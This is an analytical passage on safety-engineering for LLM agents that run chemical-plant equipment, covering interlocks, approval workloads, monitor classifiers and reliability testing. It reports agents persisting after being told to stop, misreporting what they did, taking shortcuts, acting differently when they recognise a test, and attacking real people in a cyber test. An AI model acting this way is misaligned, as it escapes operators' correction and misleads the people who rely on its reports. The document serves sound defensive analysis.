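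An unchecked GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew out more liquid. The drum emptied faster, and the plant stopped at minute 23. The time between the start of the leak and the stop fell from 36 minutes to 13. If a maintenance crew had needed 20 minutes to isolate the leak, the agent's command would have left them too little time.

With the simulation check, the same model cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, so less liquid had to return from the drum. The liquid in the drum then lasted until the experimenters ended the leak.

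Giving the models more information did not reliably replace this check. In follow-up trials on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini descriptions of the control loops and the plant's behaviour. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining.

### A perfect forecast and a stopped clock

The simulation check would be less reliable at a real plant. In *OperAItor*, the forecast started from an exact copy of the plant, including the current fault. A real simulator would have to estimate the size of the leak from imperfect sensors, and might model the rest of the plant inaccurately too.

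The experimenters also paused the plant while the agent and the checks worked. GPT-5 nano took an average of 28 seconds per decision with rules and 118 with simulation. Mistral, running on a local computer, took 405 seconds with simulation. An unattended plant stops about 414 seconds after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, so without the pause, Mistral would have had about nine seconds left to notice the fault and start the spare pump.

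All four models are small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how checks can help or hinder an agent than of how often a current leading model would make these mistakes.

### When a second attempt doesn't help

The cycle of proposing, checking and trying again works well when the plant is simple enough to describe as a set of states and permitted moves. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route back to normal operation in all 180 randomly generated examples, with at most five corrections.

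*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor, again with small models. On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. GPT-4o-mini never left out an actuator that the plan needed, but when a pump was wearing out, 71 of the model's 184 activations were unnecessary. This kind of mistake would matter at the solvent tank, where an agent might correctly start the transfer pump but also open the drain.

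When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten runs, typically after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini recovered in only four, and feedback never helped it recover when its first proposal had failed. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct small mistakes but can't compensate for a model's misunderstanding of the fault. After five unsuccessful corrections, a fixed fallback policy took over, which is a sensible limit if the process can wait that long.

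*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching the check to the decision. A rule check takes almost no computation and can reject a valve that doesn't exist or a forbidden route. Only a simulation can show that the plant can't reach a permitted temperature because the cooling is already at its maximum. For real plants, the tutorial advises logging which model version made each decision and replaying recorded faults after every update.

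*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that some models responded cautiously to events the written procedure didn't cover, with commands such as an emergency stop or a call to an operator. Calling an operator is usually reasonable, but an emergency stop could cause a reactor that needs stirring to overheat, so it has to pass a check too.

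### A coating machine that enforces its own limits

Agents have also worked on real equipment behind fixed limits. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote recipes for a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a solid target to form a thin film on a surface. The task was to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick.

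The machine's control software checks every command against the permissions of the agent's access key and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to an operator at the control panel. The key let the agent run recipes but not command individual devices. The agent also couldn't edit the calibration records or the measurements used to judge its mirrors.

The first two mirrors had layer pairs about 20% too thick, mainly because carbon built up faster than the rate in the laboratory's records. After seeing the measurements, the agent corrected its recipe, and the error fell to 2.3% and then 0.8%, within the researchers' 3% tolerance.

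The safety layer had allowed the recipe used for the two bad mirrors. It also allowed a complete run with no mirror blank in the holder, because neither the software nor the agent could detect that the operator had forgotten to load one. The limits protected the machine but did not ensure a usable mirror, and no later command could recover the coating material or the hours of machine time.

Penkov and colleagues also list ways in which the software could mislead an agent:

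| What happened or could happen | The same problem at the sewer gate |
|---|---|
| A command returned "success" as soon as the software accepted it, before any interlock had acted | The agent reports the gate shut while it is still open |
| The connection could fail after a command had arrived but before the reply | The agent repeats a command that has already taken effect |
| An abort returned about 30 seconds before the machine was safe | An operator approaches too early |
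| A fault pause closed no valves and left the gas flowing, because nobody had defined a holding state | The agent pauses while solvent keeps running |

Their remedy for the first two problems is to read the equipment's state after every command. Repeating a command to shut a gate does little harm, but repeating one that adds 100 litres of solvent could overfill a tank.

The researchers recorded 16 defects in the software and its set-up, and attributed none to the agent. Penkov owns the company that makes the control software, but that gives him little reason to blame the software rather than the agent. The agent did make poor decisions. When the machine rejected its uploads because the machine was under local control, the agent kept checking for access even though it had been instructed to stop. Nobody deliberately tried to get past the safety layer, so the trial doesn't show how well it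 would withstand a determined attempt.

### One guarded path into a drying plant

In Joo and Kim's air-drying plant, the fixed code refused 25 of the agents' commands. Eleven of these would have changed the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint, so the total overstates how badly the agents behaved.

An agent that learns its limits only from refusals will still cross any limit that isn't in the code. Agents can also persist after being refused. One kept requesting changes after reaching its cumulative limit, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

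The agents' reports were a poor record of events. In runs with GLM-5.2, a large open model, 24% to 68% of the factual claims were unsupported by the readings the agent had at the time. The range was 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. One agent twice found that a setpoint it claimed to have changed was still at its old value, and blamed the plant. Joo and Kim therefore recommend using the fixed code's log as the record of what happened.

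They also used recorded data to test ways of giving agents knowledge about the plant. Adding a written description of the plant to the prompt raised the share of trials in which agents avoided the most tempting mistake from 60.5% to 80.2%. But when past incidents were available only through a search tool, the agents used it in just 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. If only the works' incident log records where the drain leads, an agent may never find out. That fact should be in its instructions, and the valve should have an interlock in case the agent ignores it.

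### A fallible operator

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, give similar advice based on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend treating an agent as a "fallible operator" and never as a safety controller. Prompts can describe limits, but the equipment's firmware, control system or other fixed code has to enforce them.

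They suggest putting a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would let the agent read selected values but write only to the few channels its task requires. This restriction would apply even if the agent wrote its own script to get around its usual tools. At the works, the gateway could leave out the drain valve on days when nobody plans to discharge waste.

Two users with valid permission can still interfere with each other, such as when an agent starts filling a tank while an operator is emptying it. Du and colleagues therefore want a lock that gives one user at a time control of an instrument. An operator must be able to take the lock from the agent, and the lock must expire safely if the agent crashes. If a command gets no reply, the software should check whether the equipment received it before sending it again.

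*APEXA* (2026) describes a data-analysis system at the same facility that runs five fixed checks before every motor command, covering limit switches, the permitted range, unusually large moves, speed and how long a motor may run. The researchers tested the checks with four language models on a simulated motor controller and reported no failures in 200 tests. Fixed code should produce the same result whichever model sends the command, so this is good evidence that the checks work as written, but not that the limits are right for a particular motor.

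Du and colleagues also recommend that a person confirm every consequential or irreversible instrument action, in addition to these fixed limits.

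## Why not have a person approve every irreversible action?

Requiring a person's approval seems to solve most of the problem. If the drain valve on a solvent tank stays shut until an operator approves the command to open it, a mistaken command does no harm unless the operator approves it by mistake.

The operator may also know something the agent doesn't, for example that the supplier phoned about a mislabelled batch. CISA's guidance says that keeping people involved in control decisions brings in this kind of context and keeps them trained for emergencies. It also holds people ultimately responsible for functional safety, and a plant can discipline an operator, but not an agent, for a bad discharge.

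A request for approval also reaches the operator before the valve opens, when there is still until noon to check the batch. An alarm comes once solvent is already running towards the sewer, which leaves someone only six minutes to act.

In the drain-or-test calculation, approval is another kind of test. Suppose each review lowers the expected value by 1, the operator never refuses to drain real waste, and the operator catches a share *c* of the mistakes. The expected value is then 3.5 + 5*c* with approval, compared with 4.5 for draining at once. If the operator catches fewer than one mistake in five, the works would do better to drain at once.

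### What an operator's response is worth

Process engineers have a similar problem with alarms, which protect a plant only if somebody responds correctly. The earlier layer-of-protection analysis assumed that the operator fails one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary safety alarm. If the plant claims more, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system and must meet IEC 61511.

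Companies have disagreed about this figure. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms* (2013) reports that some gave operators no credit and others allowed a hundredfold reduction in risk. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) argues that a hundredfold reduction is impossible even with a perfect operator, because in its examples the equipment alone fails 2.4% to 4.5% of the time. It recommends a PFD of at least 0.5 if a plant hasn't shown that its alarm system works well. If the PFD were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the safety function on the solvent tank would need SIL 3 rather than SIL 2.

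Trained operators can do well when they have time and know what to do. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes drills at three companies in which operators had to respond to critical alarms, such as a high level in an ammonia absorber. The operators passed all 98 tests, with average response times of 2 to 7 minutes when they had 10 to 30 minutes to act.

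These drills are only partial evidence about approvals. The tester handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the operator didn't have to notice it. Someone who reviews an agent's requests has to spot the one bad request among many good ones, which is a different skill.

### Time, information and a clear choice

Bridges and colleagues advise allowing more than 5 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 for one that requires work out in the plant. If the operator has less than 15 minutes in total, they want further evidence before the plant counts the response as a safeguard. They also prefer the time allowed to be no more than half of what the process permits. For solvent running towards the boundary gate, that is half of six minutes, or three, which is less than either minimum. The works therefore can't count on an operator to shut the gate, let alone to read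 the agent's request to shut it, think it over and approve it.

People need more time for complicated decisions. Bridges and colleagues cite estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and a 99% chance after 40. A plant can't count on operators to diagnose a novel fault correctly. This is a problem for approvals, because an agent ought to ask for approval especially when a situation is unfamiliar.

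The person approving also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent misreads the batch label and writes "waste" in the request, an operator who sees nothing else will probably approve it. The request should also show the laboratory's record and the reading from the gate's position sensor.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for the coding agent Claude Code. A second model automatically checks the agent's commands. It is given the commands and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. When the developers included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check performed worse on real cases where the agent had overstepped. People may be just as easy to persuade, so an operator could look at the command and the readings before the agent's reasons.

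It also matters who the approver is. Under the rules that Bridges and colleagues describe, a plant can't rely on an operator to correct a situation caused by that operator's own mistake. The manager who wants the tank empty by noon is therefore a poor choice to approve draining it, because he or she may share the assumption that led the agent to propose the action.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks that every alarm have a defined response, and an approval request should likewise come with defined choices. "Open valve 4?" gives the operator very little information. A better request would state that 1,000 litres will enter the public sewer, that nobody can recover it after six minutes, and that there is no laboratory result yet. It would then let the operator choose whether to drain the tank, test the batch first, or leave the tank full and postpone the cleaning.

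### A budget for requests

Even good approval requests fail if there are too many of them. The main guides to alarm systems are EEMUA 191 (from an association of equipment users), the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their limits. In steady operation, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console, because an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor.

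Suppose the tank agent takes 500 actions in an eight-hour shift, and each approval request takes the operator ten minutes, as an alarm does. The table shows how the operator's workload depends on the share of actions that need approval.

| Share needing approval | Requests per shift | Average gap | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 hours | 40 minutes |
| 2% | 10 | 48 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
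| 9.6% | 48 | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| 40% | 200 | 2.4 minutes | 33 hours |

An operator could handle ten requests a shift, but 200 would take more than four shifts' work. Even at two minutes each, they would fill 6 hours and 40 minutes, leaving little time for other work. Two hundred requests a shift is 25 an hour. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the guides put the limit for what is manageable over a long period at 12 alarms an hour.

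The 0.8% in the first row comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's models. It is the share of actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But a model made these judgements, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. If an agent ran an instrument that uses up its samples, a much larger share of its actions would be irreversible.

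How many actions need approval also depends on how carefully the plant sorts them. A rule that requires approval for every physical change, as Waghmare and Sufi's default does, would use up the available approvals on harmless transfers between tanks.

The operator may already have too many alarms to take on approval requests. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA benchmark of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. A control room with 1,500 alarms a day gets 500 per shift, so even ten requests from an agent would be too many until someone reduced the number of alarms.

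Averages also understate the load on an operator at the worst moments. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an incident at the oil company Esso. The company's investigators later counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. An agent is likely to send the most approval requests during an incident like this, when the operator has the least time to read them.

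### What people do with permission prompts

Software agents provide much more data on approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The same article describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

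If a reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes, asking for approval at the solvent tank is worth 4.2, less than the 4.5 from draining at once. Plant operators should catch more, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and didn't know that the study was measuring what they approved. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was making the automatic check the default. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and an operator with 200 requests a shift would reach the fiftieth within two hours.

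The testers added very little to the automatic check, which let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers caught six of those, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

An automatic check can't fully replace a careful person either. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

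The check could help keep requests within the budget. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests, which would mean about 43 needless requests in a shift of 500 actions. A slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or two requests, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A plant with few irreversible actions could avoid this trade-off by sending all of them to an operator, regardless of the check's result.

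People who get too many approval requests also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing rule that approves certain commands automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. If operators at a chemical plant did the same, an agent could open the drain valve without anyone reviewing the decision, even though the plant's procedure still required approval.

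Anthropic's earlier study offers a more favourable interpretation. Experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules that require approval for every action. Watching and stepping in makes sense for code, which a user can test before release, but at the drain it works only if the person steps in within six minutes.

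### Five kinds of approval

Approving one command at a time is only one way to involve a person:

| Kind | At the solvent tank | Best suited to | If someone must act within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single approval | An operator releases one drain command | Rare actions that can wait | Too slow |
| Two-person approval | An operator and a laboratory technician both release it | Rare actions with a very large possible loss | Slower still |
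| Approval of a plan | An operator approves the morning's transfers together | Long jobs with predictable steps | Works only if the plan includes the response |
| Delayed execution | The command waits an hour, and anyone can cancel it | Jobs where delay costs little | Too slow |
| Standing limit | The agent may discharge up to 50 litres of confirmed waste per shift | Small, frequent actions | Works, because nobody has to answer |

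Two-person approval helps only if both people check properly. If each relies on the other and misses 40% of bad commands, together they miss 16% even if their errors are unrelated. One careful person who misses 10% would do better. Giving the two people different jobs works better, with the technician confirming what is in the tank and the operator confirming where it will go.

For a hazard as specific as the drain, equipment may be cheaper and more reliable than a second person. Bridges and colleagues recommend captive keys, which stay locked in one valve until it is in a safe position and then unlock another. They estimate the probability of failure on demand at 0.01 and the cost at $500 to $1,000.

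An operator who approves a whole plan makes one substantial decision instead of many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests they read the plans more carefully, though many rejections may be about style or method rather than danger. The approval should lapse if the facts change. If an operator approves a transfer at eight o'clock, when the holding tank is empty, that approval should no longer count at ten if the tank then contains another solvent.

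Delaying an irreversible command gives people time to cancel it, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deleted volumes. The weakness is that the command still runs if nobody objects. For the drain, the works could instead let the command expire after an hour unless someone approves it. The control system should also check the tank again just before the valve opens.

A standing limit lets a person decide in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. The limit has to be narrow, unlike most of the rules that Claude Code's users wrote for themselves. Fixed code has to cap the total discharged as well as the size of each discharge, because otherwise the agent could empty the tank 50 litres at a time.

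Whichever kind it chooses, the works can test its reviewers by occasionally disconnecting the valve and sending them a wrong request. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event. The works could therefore justify a failure rate of one in ten only if its reviewers missed no more than one planted request in 20.

In an emergency, waiting for approval can itself cause the permanent loss, so the agent should have standing permission to shut the boundary gate, which someone can reopen later. Actions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as draining a tank that is about to rupture, are harder to handle. Engineers should decide in advance when the plant will take them and build those decisions into its fixed logic, because neither the agent nor an operator with a few seconds to answer is likely to judge well.

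## How could anyone verify that an agent is cautious enough?

Before the works gives an agent access to the drain valve, someone has to decide whether the agent is cautious enough. That judgement combines three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The agent has to recognise that opening the drain is irreversible while the boundary gate is open. Testers can check this with labelled cases. The agent also has to choose well, by testing the batch before it drains anything. Testers have to judge this by what the agent does rather than what it says, because the PocketOS agent could still explain its rule after breaking it. When the agent chooses badly, a barrier such as an interlock has to stop the command. Testers can check the barriers without the agent by sending bad commands themselves.

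### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent gets each decision wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes *n* decisions without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, the testers need enough decisions that an agent with an error rate of *p* would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule works for failures per hour.

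| Target | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 wrong drain decision in 100 | 300 decisions |
| PFD of 0.002, as for the tank's safety function | 1,500 demands |
| PFD of 0.0001 | 30,000 demands |
| 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, as for the agent that errs monthly | 1.3 billion hours, or about 150,000 years |

If the test plan allows one failure, the number of demands required rises from 3/PFD to about 4.7/PFD, which is almost 2,400 for a PFD of 0.002. The zero-failure test also rejects many agents that are better than the target. An agent with half the target error rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74%.

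The first three rows are achievable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that when they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Rarely used functions are the easiest to test, because a simulator can run through years of decisions quickly. In *OperAItor*, GPT-5 nano with rules took 28 seconds per decision. At that speed, it could make 30,000 simulated decisions in about ten days. Someone or something also has to judge whether each decision was right, which may take longer than making it.

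### Rates that testing can't reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

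Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed each bug they found and extrapolated from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should expect of software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

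*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours but only about a 1% chance of another 100,000. An observer can justify more confidence only with other evidence. To claim a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the observer would have to have more or less believed that claim before the test began.

Data from a command and control system show that debugging brings smaller gains the longer it goes on. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures get fixed early, so the remaining faults are ones that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

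A developer's good reputation provides only limited assurance. If its last ten agents all met their target and the works has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very hard.

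If the works has good barriers, the agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Without them, the works would have to show that the agent alone overfills the tank no more than 0.00002 times a year. That would take 150,000 years of failure-free operation on one tank, or 150 years on 1,000 identical ones. Improving the agent wouldn't shorten this test, because even a perfect agent would have to run that long.

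### Why an agent's record may not carry over

The 3/*p* rule applies only if the agent that passed the test is the one that runs the plant. A new model version or a changed prompt restarts the count, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions can change without anyone updating it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can make software much worse by adding a new fault, and that only another long run without failures would rule this out. Repeating 1,500 decisions in a simulator at 28 seconds each takes about 12 hours, so the works could do it after every update, but repeating a year of real operation would be harder.

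The test cases also have to occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose the holding tank is out of service on 2% of days, and the agent makes the wrong choice on 10% of those days and no others. Its true error rate is 0.2%. If the holding tank works in every test case, the agent will have a perfect record whether it is tested on 1,500 decisions or a million.

Testing an agent on a new scenario usually provides more evidence than repeating an old one. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 50 times each and the agent's errors depend mainly on the scenario, the 1,500 results provide evidence closer to that of 30 independent decisions. A test with no failures would then show only that the agent fails in fewer than about 10% of such scenarios. Similarly, copies of a model running at many plants accumulate many operating hours but provide little evidence about how the model would handle a situation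 that none of the plants has encountered.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike ordinary software, a language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

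A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which a judge reviewed readings of the model's internal state. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model more or less careful.

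One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. Still, Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other traps, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task not designed as a trap.

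Suppose the tank agent recognises 96% of tests and never makes a mistake in those, but drains good solvent in 1% of the decisions it believes are real. Its error rate is then 0.04% in testing and 1% at the works, where it believes every decision is real. It has a 55% chance of completing 1,500 test decisions without an error, and that result would seem to show a true error rate below 0.2%.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack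 would harm real people. A tank agent that took the real drain for a simulated one could do permanent damage while believing that nothing was at stake.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model knew it was being tested.

This problem affects more than one developer's models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes it a research priority to develop tests that still work when models know they are being tested.

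The works can at least measure the problem by giving the agent the same drain decisions with and without a notice that they are part of a test. If the agent checks the batch more often with the notice, its clean test record overstates its caution. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised the test without the notice. Live plant data would make the test more convincing, as long as the agent's commands don't reach the valves.

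### Proving the filter instead of the model

An interlock works the same way in a test as in real operation, and it may be small enough to check completely. The logic that opens the solvent tank's supply valve has four yes-or-no inputs: the request, the hatch, the drain and the trip. They have 16 possible combinations, and the valve should open in exactly one. The latch on the trip adds eight more cases, depending on whether the level is high, whether someone is pressing reset and whether the trip was already latched.

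An engineer can check all 24 cases in an afternoon, and the result then holds for any message the agent might send. A program can check larger filters, such as the shield for the hot-water tank. No comparable check exists for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to list.

*Design for validation* recommends building a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can determine accurately. One such quantity is how often the agent will misread a batch label. A level sensor's failure rate is much easier to establish, since thousands of similar sensors have already been in service.

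Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can also fall short, because it can contain mistakes and even a correct one applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. The 24 cases don't cover a faulty hatch switch or a pipe missing from the drawing. Bridge engineers allow for such gaps by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, but the works can add a similar margin to physical quantities, for example by setting the trip lower than the calculation allows.

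### Making rare failures happen

If the agent sends an overfill command once in ten years, it would take 15,000 years to get 1,500 demands on the trip. Testers can instead send the bad command themselves, or break something, and see how the agent and the barriers respond. Engineers call this fault injection.

| Injected fault | What the agent should do | What should happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
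| The level gauge sticks at 700 litres during filling | Notice that the level has stopped rising, and stop the flow | The separate sensor trips the supply valve at 1,100 litres |
| The batch record wrongly says "waste" | Compare it with the laboratory's result | The drain stays shut, because no technician has turned the key |
| The software reports the gate shut while it is open | Read the gate's position sensor | The drain's permissive keeps it shut |
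| The agent loses its connection during a transfer | Nothing, since it can't | An ordinary controller takes over and finishes or stops safely |

The testers should score the two right-hand columns separately. If the agent misses the stuck gauge and the trip stops the overfill, the barrier passes but the agent fails. A score based only on whether the tank overflowed would hide the agent's mistake.

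Fault injection shows how the plant responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur, and it covers only faults that someone thought of. It also cannot replace periodic tests of the safety function. Closing a valve 1,500 times in a week shows that the design works, but it does not show that the valve will close after standing open for six months, when it has had time to stick.

Many of these trials would be too dangerous with solvent in the tank. In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, the agent and the plant's real controllers run against a simulated tank, which sends them the signals that real sensors would. The simulated tank keeps filling while the model computes its next command, so the trial can reveal a correct command that arrives too late. It can also reveal misleading replies from the control software, like those Penkov and colleagues found on their coating machine. A final trial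 with water in the real pipes would show where the liquid goes, including into a sewer that the simulation left out.

### Access in stages

After these trials, the works could give the agent more authority in steps. In shadow mode, the agent sees live data and proposes commands, but nobody carries them out. Misra and colleagues define three further levels in ADMITBench. An advisory agent may only recommend checks and give explanations. A supervised agent may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous agent may act within a fixed set of commands and limits. At any level, poor evidence or an abnormal situation can reduce the agent's authority, but the agent can't gain authority by arguing for it.

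Shadow mode gathers evidence slowly when decisions are rare. If a plant considers draining a tank once a week, a year without errors gives 52 correct decisions, which is only enough to show that the error rate is below about 6%. Skipping the laboratory test would require an error rate below 1%, and showing that takes 300 correct decisions without an error, or almost six years. Several plants could pool their records if they used the same model version and had similar tanks, but for most sites it is cheaper to keep testing every batch.

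Shadow mode also can't show how an agent handles its own mistakes. If the agent proposes overfilling the tank, the operator doesn't do it, so the agent never has to deal with the rising level. It first faces those situations when it gets real control, which is a good reason to start with small quantities and reversible transfers.

### Multiplying the barriers

The works can now estimate how likely a bad outcome is with every barrier in place. Suppose the agent sends an overfill command in 1 job in 1,000. An action check misses 1 in 20 of these commands, and the interlock on the supply valve has a PFD of 0.002. The chance that a job overfills the tank is:

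0.001 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

At a tolerable rate of 0.00002 overflows a year, the agent could do 200 jobs a year. If the check runs in the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 allows the works to claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for it, so the works could plan for only 100 jobs a year.

Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10 million directly would take 30 million jobs without an overflow. Demonstrating each barrier's failure rate separately would take only 3,000 jobs, 60 bad commands for the check and 1,500 demands on the interlock, all without a failure. This works only if each barrier fails no more often than usual in the cases that get past the others.

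That assumption fails if two barriers share a part. Suppose the check and the interlock read the same level sensor, and a sensor stuck at a low reading accounts for 1.8% of the overfill commands that the check misses. The interlock will miss those too. Its chance of failure in the cases that reach it is then 0.018 + 0.982 × 0.002, or about 2%:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1 million

If the interlock shares a sensor, overflows become ten times as likely, and the agent can be allowed to do only 20 jobs a year. The separate tests would all still pass, as long as the sensor was working on the day of the tests. To make up for the added risk, the developer would have to reduce the agent's errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Giving the interlock its own sensor would achieve the same thing and be far easier to verify.

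Systems can have the same weaknesses even when they share no parts. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A smudged batch label, for example, is likely to be hard to read for the agent, for a second model that checks the agent, and perhaps for the operator.

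Testing can easily miss such a link. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a rate more than 300 times too low. The works should therefore look for shared causes by freezing each sensor's reading in turn and checking which barriers still work.

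### Putting the evidence together

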